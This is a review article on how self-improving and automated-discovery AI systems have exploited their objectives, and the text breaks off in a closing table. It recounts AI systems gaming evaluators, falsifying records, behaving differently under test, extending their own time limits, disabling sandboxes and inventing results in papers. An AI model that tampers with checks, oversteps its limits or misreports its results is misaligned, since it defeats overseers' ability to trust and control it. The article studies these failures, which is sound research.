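# How automated-discovery and self-improving AI systems have exploited their own objectives

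## How these systems work and what exploiting an objective means

The AI Scientist (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) is a system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, draft a paper on the results and review the paper. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code and tests each new version on programming tasks. In both, an automatic score largely determines what the system builds on next. Both changed their code in ways their designers had not planned. The AI Scientist relaunched itself and extended its own time limit, according to the company Sakana AI, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removed markers used to detect false tool use.

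### The loop

A run begins with one program, written by people, in an archive, which is the stored set of versions from which later ones branch. The system picks a parent from the archive, and a foundation model (a large pretrained model, usually a language model) proposes an edit to it. A runner, the outer program that launches jobs and enforces limits on time, storage and processes, executes the edited version. An evaluator, which may be a test suite, a timer or another model, gives the result a numerical score. The system then stores the new version with its score or discards it, and picks a parent again.

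For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues repeated this 80 times. Their first agent had two tools, a command shell and a simple file editor. On each turn, a separate language model read the log of a task the parent had failed and wrote a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then carried out the request on its own code. The researchers tested the child on ten tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports for Python software, and on fifty more if it could still edit code. They tested the strongest versions on a further 140 tasks. Over the run, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

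The score does not decide what stays in this archive. Any child that compiles and can still edit code goes in, however badly it does on the benchmark. The score acts one step later, on the choice of parents. An agent with score α and n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and the system draws parents in proportion to w. The first factor climbs steeply around a score of 0.5. The second shrinks with each working child, so strong agents with few descendants come up most often. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible.

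The AI Scientist follows the same outline more loosely, and its new ideas have no single parent. The model writes each idea from a prompt that contains the archive of earlier ideas and can include the review scores of finished papers. It then edits a small working experiment, such as a script that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and runs up to five rounds of experiments. When a run crashes or takes too long, the system sends the error back to its coding assistant, which can try up to four more times.

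### What each kind of system can edit

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights of the foundation model and Σ is the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and control logic), which many engineers call a harness. A system can improve by changing either part. In the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, θ stays fixed and all edits are to code or text, though which code is edited depends on the kind of system.

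The AI Scientist writes experiment code and, by design, can change only the experiment script, the plotting script, its notes and the text of the paper. Its designers set everything else, including the order of the phases, the time allowed for an experiment and the reviewer that scores the paper. However, the coding assistant could edit the experiment code without restriction, and Lu and colleagues report that this occasionally led to unexpected outcomes.

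A second kind of system searches for a better program. It changes the candidate program, while the model that proposes changes, the evaluator and the rule for keeping candidates are separate from that program. The AI CUDA Engineer, which looks for faster code for graphics chips, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms, are examples. Another is Automated Design of Agentic Systems, in which a fixed "meta-agent" writes other agents and tests them on a benchmark.

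Self-improving agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite their own harness, so a better file-editing tool built in one generation can help make the edits in the next. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the original agent make all the edits, which turns their system into a program search of the second kind. That version scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, against 50.0% for the full system. One full run cost about $22,000, and the three reported repeat runs were on Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark of tasks in several programming languages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

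The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is not entirely clear about which parts of the system the agent can modify. The main text states that the agent cannot change how the archive is maintained or how parents are selected. The ethics statement, however, says that self-modification covers the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses". If the second description is accurate, the agent could edit some of the code that produces its score.

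### True value and proxy score

Let x be a version of the program, u(x) its true value, meaning how well it does what the designers want, and p(x) its proxy score, the number the system uses to select versions. An edit that turns x into x′ exploits the objective if it raises the proxy score without raising the true value, that is, if p(x′) > p(x) while u(x′) ≤ u(x).

Suppose the designers want an agent that can fix a certain kind of bug, and the evaluator tests it on ten such bugs. The true value is the share of unseen bugs the agent would fix. Version A is the starting point, and the other three versions are each derived directly from it.

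| Version | What changed | p | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | a better file-editing tool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | stored answers to five test bugs that A failed | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| D | stored answers to nine test bugs, in place of most of the general repair code | 0.90 | 0.10 |

B is a real improvement. C and D exploit the objective, and D also does harm. A has three working children and the others have none, so the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents gives weights of about 0.07 to A, 0.50 to B and 0.98 each to C and D. The next parent is C or D in about 78% of draws and B in about 20%.

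Machine learning researchers usually call all this reward hacking, but the formal definitions are mostly stricter. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies, or rules for acting, where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. Going from A to D fits this definition because p rises and u falls, but going from A to C does not, because u stays level. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under a base policy. With A as the base policy, D again counts as hacking and C does not.

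The wider definition is more useful for a system with an archive, because version C takes parent slots from B even though it leaves the agent no worse than before. Once B is in the archive, C meets even the strict definition of Skalse and colleagues, because it scores higher than B on p but lower on u.

A proxy reward can be incomplete without being exploitable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on both, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. Only the second proxy can be exploited, though both look like the same sort of simplification. Skalse and colleagues also prove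 that, over all possible randomised policies, only trivial proxies are safe from this kind of reversal.

In practice, nobody observes u, so designers estimate it with a held-out test that the system never encounters during its search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, up from 14.2% for the original agent, which is good evidence of a real gain. A second check, which swapped the underlying model, gave weaker evidence. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 14.2% to 30.7%, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the same changes raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3%. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation, though most of the gain seems to have depended on using o3-mini. This is not exploitation, because u still rose, but p alone would have overstated the improvement.

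### Where an exploit can land

Stored answers, as in C and D, are in the experiment code or the candidate program itself, and nothing around the program changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine could have produced such an exploit because its diagnosing model received the benchmark's private tests in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hard-coded solutions would have been an easy way to score well, but report finding none when they read the logs and code changes by hand.

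Other exploits change the run limits. An experiment that hits its time limit produces no score, so an edit that lengthens the limit can turn a failure into a result. To count this as an exploit, we have to extend u slightly to include the designers' wish that a run stay within a budget. Otherwise, a longer run with a sound result would look like a success.

A system can exploit its evaluator by editing the code that computes the score, or by producing something that the unchanged evaluator scores too highly. The AI Scientist's reviewer was quite vulnerable to the second. On 500 papers submitted to a 2022 machine-learning conference, it nearly matched human reviewers in balanced accuracy (0.65 against 0.66), but it accepted 31% of the papers that should have been rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. A system that selects on such reviews can raise p with weak papers, without changing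 the reviewer.

Finally, a system can falsify the records of its results. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a mostly harmless change in which two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The evaluator works correctly, but the archive holds a false score. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's parent-selection rule, a false 1.0 would remove the version from the pool of parents, while a false 0.9 for an agent that really scores 0.2 would multiply its selection weight by about twenty.

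Wang and colleagues divide the harness more finely, into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. Selection means choosing which versions to keep or promote, and propagation means supplying code, records and memory to later rounds. They classify each operation by what it does rather than by the file it sits in, which is sensible for systems that reorganise their own files.

A system is tampering if it alters its limits, its evaluator or its records, but not if it finds an odd solution that leaves them alone. This distinction comes from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a reward signal. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems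 and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. In its running example, an agent earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. The agent could alter the function that does the counting, or it could corrupt the information that function receives about the goal area. Under the paper's test, the agent has done the first if it caused the failure of a condition the designers relied on, e.g. that the source code of the reward function stays as written.

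Skalse and colleagues find the distinction between tampering and misspecified reward imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering, in which case tampering would be one more kind of misspecified reward. That is a fair mathematical point, but the distinction is easier to apply to programs that edit code, since comparing files before and after usually shows whether the evaluator, the limits or the stored results changed. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as a program that prints a false line into a log that the evaluator later reads.

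### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these exploits predates the systems. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

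Goodhart's law is too loose to serve as an explanation because it covers several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional, requires only noise. If the score p equals the true value u plus a random error, selecting the highest p favors lucky errors, so the winner's true value will on average be lower than its score. No choice of proxy avoids this, but more measurement reduces it. If tasks are treated as independent draws, an agent that solves 40% of them has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. This reduction justified testing the top Darwin Gödel Machine agents on extra tasks.

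Extremal failures occur when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Ten test bugs are a reasonable gauge of an agent that does not contain the answers, but a search over all programs will also find agents that do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. In causal failures, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which does nothing for learning, and the overwritten accuracy is the same kind of failure. Adversarial failures involve a second party with its own goals, like the people in a well-known and perhaps apocryphal story who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

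How bad the outcome gets depends on how much p and u can differ. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, and that long tails make harm more likely. This result holds in the limit, which a score capped at 100% never reaches, so it is at best a guide. Still, a two-line edit to a record can give an agent that merits 20% a score of 90%, a discrepancy that ordinary measurement error rarely produces.

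### Exploitation without intent

Sakana AI wrote that the AI Scientist "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success". The word "tries" suggests a purpose. Whether a language model has purposes is a hard question, but the definition above does not depend on the answer. Applying it requires two versions, their scores and an estimate of u. Wang and colleagues treat tampering the same way. An auditor must be able to assign their labels by comparing the code and records before and after a change, without reference to the model's intent. They also do not require that the change helped the version that made it, so they count an edit that corrupts a record and lowers the score as tampering, even though it does not exploit the objective.

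A system can exploit its objective without intending to, because the loop responds to the score and has no access to the reason for an edit. Suppose a model repairs a test script and accidentally makes crashed tests count as passes. The score rises, so that version is more likely to be chosen as a parent, and its descendants inherit the mistake. The loop would treat the same edit identically if the model had made it in order to cheat. Only the adversarial mechanism, one of the four behind Goodhart's law, requires a party with goals of its own. Similarly, when Everitt and colleagues write that an agent has an "instrumental goal" to tamper, they mean only that the agent can cause some event and that the event would increase its reward. They leave open how much reasoning an agent needs to find it.

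The designers' intent is harder to establish, because u is defined by what they wanted and they seldom write that down in full. A time limit may be there to save money, in which case a longer run defeats its purpose even if the result is sound. It may instead be there to stop programs that hang, in which case a longer run that finishes does not defeat its purpose. People can reasonably disagree over whether the extension was exploitation, but they can settle whether the program changed its own limit by reading the code.

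## Cases before 2024: Eurisko, digital evolution and the Self-Taught Optimizer

Programs that revise their own rules are much older than language models, and their designers were reporting exploits by the early 1980s. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts in fields such as number theory, chip design and wargames, as well as new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, attributes the limits of his earlier program, AM, to its failure to find powerful heuristics for the fields it uncovered. The obvious remedy was to let a program explore heuristics as another field.

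### Eurisko and the rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored everything it knew, including its heuristics, as records with named slots. A heuristic's slots held its conditions, its actions, its creator (a person or another heuristic) and its worth, a number from 0 to 1000. Eurisko adjusted worth with experience. In one wargame, an energy gun started with a worth of 500 as a weapon, which Eurisko lowered to 100 over many simulated battles in which armour stopped the gun. A second number, for the gun's worth as a subject of study, fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies with other weapons led nowhere. Lenat gives no formula for these adjustments, but says the second kind of worth reflected how compact a record was, how little computing time it had wasted, and how many good analogies and modifications had come from it. Other things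 being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with higher worth.

Because a heuristic was a record like any other, heuristics could also rewrite one another. One heuristic was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied this to a heuristic called H12 and replaced an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version passed a quick first check of relevance much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have blocked the change, such as a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in any heuristic's conditions. It gave each of these only some chance of being followed, tracked their results, and eventually kept that rule and a variant of another.

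One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote for itself, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see what it was doing so well. After monitoring it, he found that whenever Eurisko produced a high-worth conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

In Eurisko, worth was the proxy score, and the true value was a rule's contribution to discovery. H59 raised its worth by falsifying the records from which Eurisko assigned credit, and it added nothing to discovery. This was tampering, of the same kind as overwriting a measured accuracy before the program saves it. Eurisko could hardly do without such records. The journalist George Johnson describes how the creator slots all held Lenat's name at first and gradually filled with the names of heuristics, which showed which rules were producing new concepts.

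Lenat found this kind of exploit particularly difficult to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add there. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Protecting code this way may rule out useful changes, but Eurisko probably lost few, since Lenat reports that its attempts to modify its own control code had always resulted in bugs. He does not list what the protected layer contained or say whether similar rules appeared afterwards, so we don't know how well the repair worked.

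Selection in Eurisko was also less automatic than in the systems of the 2020s. While Eurisko was designing fleets for the wargame, Lenat reviewed its results every morning, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He would probably have soon noticed a rule with a worth of 999. He was also lucky at least once, when another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic that Eurisko had written and was itself among the first eliminated.

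Eurisko's wargame fleets were odd solutions that the rules allowed, not tampering. Players designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits under more than a hundred pages of rules, and Eurisko's fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Many of its best ideas were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

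Eurisko exploited its objective if the aim was good naval design. But Lenat says his aim was to win the tournament, in which case the score matched the goal and nothing went wrong. The organisers had a different aim, and after Eurisko's first win they changed the rules to close the loopholes it had found. Eurisko then found others in the new rules.

### Evolved programs that passed their tests

In the decades after Eurisko, similar stories circulated among researchers who evolve programs, mostly by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gathered 32 of them, chosen from 90 that researchers had submitted about their own work. In a typical system of this kind, an algorithm copies a candidate program, changes the copy at random and breeds from the copies that score best on a "fitness function". The system contains no language model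 or anything else that could understand the fitness function, so these cases are good evidence that exploitation needs only variation and selection.

Several of them involve automatic software repair. GenProg evolved patches for buggy code and scored each patched version by the number of tests it passed. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether any number in the output was larger than the one after it. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. Lehman and colleagues do not record how the researchers noticed, though anyone who looked at the output would have seen the problem. Also testing that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have closed the loophole.

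In separate experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, stored in text files, and rewarded small differences. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once. The researchers inspected them by hand and found that they were still plainly broken. One program had deleted the files of correct answers. With those files missing, the test function gave that program and all the others perfect scores.

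In both cases the evaluator accepted something empty or missing as correct, but only the second is tampering. The empty list left the evaluator unchanged, whereas the deletion removed files it needed and changed the scores of programs that had not deleted anything. When every candidate has a perfect score, selection no longer favours any of them, so the program that deleted the files gained no lasting advantage and the search stopped working.

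In another project with GenProg, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computation. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time and so never reached the limit. The researchers presumably also wanted the programs to finish, but the limit covered only computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg eventually produced properly repaired programs in all three cases, after researchers changed the fitness function or banned particular behaviour.

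### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria, a digital evolution researcher, was studying how digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing resources, adapt to high mutation rates. He wanted to separate robustness to mutation from the advantage of copying faster. Organisms could speed up by performing certain computational tasks, so he set out to remove every mutation that made an organism faster. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured its replication rate. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

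Replication rates should then have stayed level, and at first they did, but later they began to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate during the test but copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside it.

Ofria changed the test so that its inputs came from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed such a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in a single test. If it survived, its descendants benefited from the task for as long as they kept passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked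 replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

The organisms in this experiment got past a filter rather than raising a score, and they did so without altering the filter. They exploited two weaknesses that are common in testing. The first test differed recognisably from normal conditions, and the second sampled too little to catch intermittent behaviour. More repetitions of the second test would have helped, because an organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

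### How people noticed

Researchers noticed most of these exploits because a number looked wrong. In 1997 the software researcher Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. He expected slow progress on a hard problem, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The simulator could not store very large forces and recorded them as zero, so a controller that braked with enormous force scored as if it had put no stress on the aircraft or pilot. When Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, some scores improved nearly tenfold. He watched the creatures and found tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. He had already changed the measure once, because creatures built as towers had scored well on the first version without moving.

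A collection of such stories over-represents exploits that are large or funny. Researchers would probably have mistaken an exploit that raised a score by 3% for progress, and those who never noticed an exploit had nothing to submit. The collection therefore shows that such exploits recur across many kinds of system, but not how often they occur. Ordinary papers do not show this either, because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually report the final, successful experiment as though it were the only one and leave out the bugs they fixed on the way.

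Fixing one flaw did not always prevent further exploitation. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their energy model to rule this out, but the next results violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

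Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used a language model in this kind of loop in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. STOP starts from a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts the model for several better versions, scores them and returns the best. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code.

Zelikman and colleagues use u for the scoring function, but here u already means true value, so let f stand for the scoring function, or utility. An improver I takes a utility f and a program s and returns a new program

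s′ = I(f, s)

ideally with f(s′) well above f(s). To score an improver, they run it on n tasks, each with its own utility and starting program, and average the results. This average is the meta-utility:

F(I) = (1/n) × [f₁(I(f₁, s₁)) + … + fₙ(I(fₙ, sₙ))]

The recursion is then

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(F, Iₜ₋₁)

The improver from the previous round appears twice on the right, once as the program being run and once as the text that program tries to improve. The language model's weights never change. STOP keeps only one improver at each step, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive.

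F measures an improver indirectly, by how well it improves other programs. This assumes that the skill carries over to improving improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge it may not. With GPT-4, the method worked on their main task, recovering a hidden rule from short strings of bits with some wrong labels. Across five runs, average performance on unseen instances rose over the first three rounds. One improved improver also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development, including a logic problem on which the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell.

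On the same main task, the utility was supposed to be accuracy, calculated by counting the matches between an array of predictions and an array of correct labels, then dividing by the number of test items. Some generated code returned its predictions in an array of a different shape. The comparison raised no error, and the reported accuracy was over 1000%. The paper does not give the shape, but NumPy, the numerical library used, can produce this result when one array is a column and the other a row, because it then compares every prediction with every label. With 40 items, half labelled 0 and half labelled 1, 800 of the 1,600 comparisons match whatever the predictions are. Dividing by 40 gives an accuracy of 2,000%.

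As with Feldt's simulator, the evaluator ran as written, but its designers had not considered the case that produced the error. An accuracy of 1000% is easy to recognize as a mistake. If the flaw had instead raised the reported accuracy from 60% to 75%, it might have looked like a successful round of self-improvement.

A held-out test would not necessarily catch such a flaw either, and STOP's own theory helps to explain why. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the meta-utility of every improver up to l characters long is within

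ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

of its expected score on new tasks from the same distribution, where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. This limits how far an improver can overfit to the tasks used in the search. However, both scores come from the same utility functions. A flaw that inflates one inflates the other, and as long as scores stay between 0 and 1, as the proof assumes, the guarantee holds while both numbers are wrong. The bound is also very loose. For programs of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 128, and with δ at 0.05, getting ε down to 0.1 takes nearly half a million tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task.

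### Ignored limits and a disabled sandbox

STOP also had limits on how often an improver could call the model and the utility. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce them, most generated programs initially kept to them. But programs that ignored the limits performed better, so the improver selected them. The model also often dropped the written limits when it revised the improver, supposedly to simplify the code. In at least one case it wrote code to create a new copy of the model object with higher limits. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits out of the improver's prompt and into the description of the utility, which the improver received but did not rewrite. This reasoning is close to Lenat's, although describing a limit does not enforce it.

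The researchers then added a sandbox, a restricted environment for running candidate code, and a setting in the improver that kept it switched on. To measure circumvention, they had each model write 10,000 separate improvements to the original improver and used a simple text search to count those that appeared to run code outside the sandbox. In a second version of the test, a comment beside the setting warned against changing it.

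| Version of the improver | GPT-4 (95% interval) | GPT-3.5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| With the warning | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

Both models' rates were slightly higher with the warning, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the generated comments that mentioned removing the sandbox, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. The researchers found no mention of anything malicious, and they describe a model's "intent" as ill-defined. A text search can miss disguised changes and count harmless ones, so the figures are approximate even for these models, and they don't show how models released since then behave.

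These are also rates for single edits, with no selection between them, whereas a full search examines many candidates. At 0.42% per edit, and treating edits as independent, 500 candidates would include at least one such change about 88% of the time. Its survival would depend on whether it raised the score, which Zelikman and colleagues did not test for the sandbox. Their results with the call limits suggest that it could, because the programs that broke those limits scored best.

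### What was known by 2024

By the time Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist in August 2024, published work already described a program that falsified its own credit records, one that deleted the correct answers, organisms that behaved differently under test, and language-model code that ignored its limits and switched off its sandbox. Drawing on their cases, Lehman and colleagues advised practitioners to doubt their own ability to specify a robust fitness function, to look at solutions as well as scores, and to search their designs for exploits as an adversary would. They connected the cases to research on AI safety, and observed that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about such systems but are still surprised by new ones. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, followed in 2026.

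Lenat and Ofria each eventually made a structural repair. Lenat put code out of the program's reach, and Ofria measured organisms in the environment where they lived. Most other repairs closed a single loophole after someone had found it. Nobody had yet measured how often a complete self-improving loop, with selection over many rounds, would exploit its score or its limits. The closest measurement was the Self-Taught Optimizer's count of single edits, and Zelikman and colleagues left it to future work to apply known techniques against reward hacking to their system.

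## The AI Scientist: relaunching itself and extending its time limit

Every AI Scientist project started from a template, which was a small folder containing a working experiment, a plotting script and the outline of a paper. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates: one on diffusion models that generate two-dimensional shapes, one on small language models, and one on "grokking", where a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. For each template, they gave four language models one or two example ideas and had each model write about 50 more.

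The model rated its own ideas for interest, novelty and feasibility, then searched the academic database Semantic Scholar and discarded ideas that were too close to published work. An open-source coding assistant called Aider planned a series of experiments and edited a file, experiment.py, to carry out the first. The runner executed the file, and Aider took notes on the results and edited the file again for the next experiment. After the experiments, Aider made the plots and wrote the paper section by section. An automated reviewer then scored the paper using the guidelines of a major machine-learning conference. Each paper cost about $10 to $15.

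In the reported runs, Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas without waiting for reviews, which let them run more in parallel. Review scores therefore did not influence later ideas and cannot explain the odd edits. The pressure to make those edits came from within each project, because an experiment had to finish before the system could write about it. Aider could edit and run the file up to 25 times per idea, with up to five experiments and up to four retries for each.

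Across all models and templates, 515 ideas passed the novelty check, but only 317 completed their experiments. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a smaller independent evaluation, found a similar failure rate, with five of twelve ideas failing because of coding errors that Aider never resolved. It also found that Aider's edits were small. Aider added an average of 529 characters to a 6,260-character template in the first round, then 118, 83, 66 and 21 in later rounds.

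### Four unexpected behaviours

In one run, the model edited the experiment file to add a system call that launched the file again. Python processes multiplied until someone intervened. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the call as Python's os.system, which waits until the command it started has finished. Each copy would therefore have stayed in memory while the next one ran.

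In another run, the model changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network's current state, at every training update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

In some cases, an experiment exceeded the time limit and the model tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Dharna and colleagues describe one edit that raised the limit from two hours to four. The model also occasionally imported unfamiliar Python libraries. Lu and colleagues consider this a safety concern, since imported code runs with the same permissions as the experiment, but they do not name the libraries or report any harm from them.

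Of these four behaviours, only the time-limit edits come close to exploiting an objective. The relaunch and the checkpoints wasted resources without improving any result, and importing a strange library does not by itself raise a score. A longer time limit could turn a failed experiment into a finished one, but the published accounts describe only attempts, and none reports that the extra time let an experiment finish.

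Lu and colleagues did not publish rates for any of these behaviours, and refer only to "one run", "another run" and "some cases". They don't say how many edited files the system ran. The total would have been nearly 13,000 if all 515 ideas had used every attempt, but it was certainly lower. The behaviours may also come from earlier test runs. We therefore can't say whether they were more or less common than the sandbox removals in the Self-Taught Optimizer, which appeared in 0.42% of GPT-4's edits.

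### Results that looked better than they were

The same paper contains clearer cases of exploitation, which drew less attention. In the language-model template, the main measure was how well a small model predicted the next character of a text. A few of the AI Scientist's ideas leaked information about later characters into the prediction, which lowered the measured error without making the model better at predicting unseen text. Lu and colleagues write that these ideas "effectively cheat". The ideas did not change the evaluator, so this was an odd solution and not tampering.

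The model also introduced false results when it wrote the paper. An early version of the writing prompt required confidence intervals and ablation studies, which remove one component at a time to measure its contribution. The model had not always run these, and it sometimes invented an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues report that they solved this by instructing it to include only results it had directly observed. The model also sometimes changed the measure of success, then compared its new result with a baseline scored on the old measure.

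One paper on diffusion models reported a "3.3% improvement" on a dataset where the error had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. The automated reviewer rejected the paper, but Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer had only partly identified the real flaws, which took some knowledge of the field to see. If review scores had influenced later ideas, the system might have built on such results.

### The dispute over "its own code"

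Under the heading "The AI Scientist Bloopers", Sakana AI described the relaunch and the time-limit edit as examples of the system "modifying and launching its own execution script". The news site Ars Technica, in *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024), described the edited file as the one that controls how the system operates.

In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the behaviours more seriously and connected them with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same things, such as resources, because these help with almost any goal. He saw the model as acquiring more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who was reminded of Eurisko. Sandberg thought that whether the time-limit edit counted as instrumental convergence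 depended largely on how well the model understood what it was doing.

nostalgebraist, a commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, examined the released code and concluded that the AI Scientist could not modify the runner, perform_experiments.py. This file is separate from experiment.py and prompts Aider, executes the experiment and enforces the time limit. However, the edited code in Sakana AI's screenshot compares Python's clock with a variable called og_t0. The runner contains nothing like this, but the released experiment templates use the same variable in their timing code, though none has a time limit at that point. The commenter suggested that an earlier template might have had one, in which case the model changed a limit inside the file it was supposed to edit.

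The commenter had a simpler explanation for the relaunch. In the prompt, the designers wrote that "we will run" a certain command after each change, and then, in capitals, that the proposed change must use this command format. They meant that a separate process would run the file, which had to remain compatible with the command. A model could easily read this as an instruction to put the command in the code. In the screenshot, the model explains the change as a way to start the next experiment automatically when the current one ends, which fits this reading.

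Lu and colleagues report that the relaunch code was in the experiment file, which supports the commenter on one point. Calling this file the system's "own execution script" is misleading at best. In the screenshot of the time-limit edit, the model's output also identifies experiment.py as the file to change. This is good evidence that the model did not rewrite the runner, at least in the published examples.

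The screenshots do not show where the edited time limit came from or whether the runner also enforced its own limit. The edited limit may have been in an earlier template, as the commenter thought, or the model may have added it while trying to deal with an earlier time-out. If the runner did enforce its own limit, it would still have stopped the experiment after two hours, even with the number in the experiment file changed to four. The commenter could not match the screenshots to any of the released experiment logs and asked the developers on the project's code page to clarify.

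The commenter also argued that nobody had told the model to leave the time limit alone, and that the edit was an ordinary move within the task that crossed no boundary. The released prompts and code contain no such instruction, although the earlier code may have contained one. The commenter seems right that the model stayed within its access, because it had permission to change the file. By Wang and colleagues' test, however, extending a limit that was in force is tampering even if the file was open to edits.

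Another commenter compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a time limit to make a failing test pass. The commenter thought the model understood the task only shallowly and tried the first fix it came up with, but still found the behaviour concerning because a constraint is still gone if a system removes it by mistake.

Mowshowitz's reading is plausible only for the extra time, which could have helped the model complete its task. The checkpoints and extra copies did not help with anything.

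### How the authors' accounts differ

The team has described these events at least three times. The accounts differ in some details, most importantly on whether the system ran in a sandbox.

| | Lu and colleagues, 2024 paper | Sakana AI, 2024 announcement | Dharna and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the relaunch code | the experiment file | "its own execution script" | "its own execution script" in the text, the experiment script in a caption |
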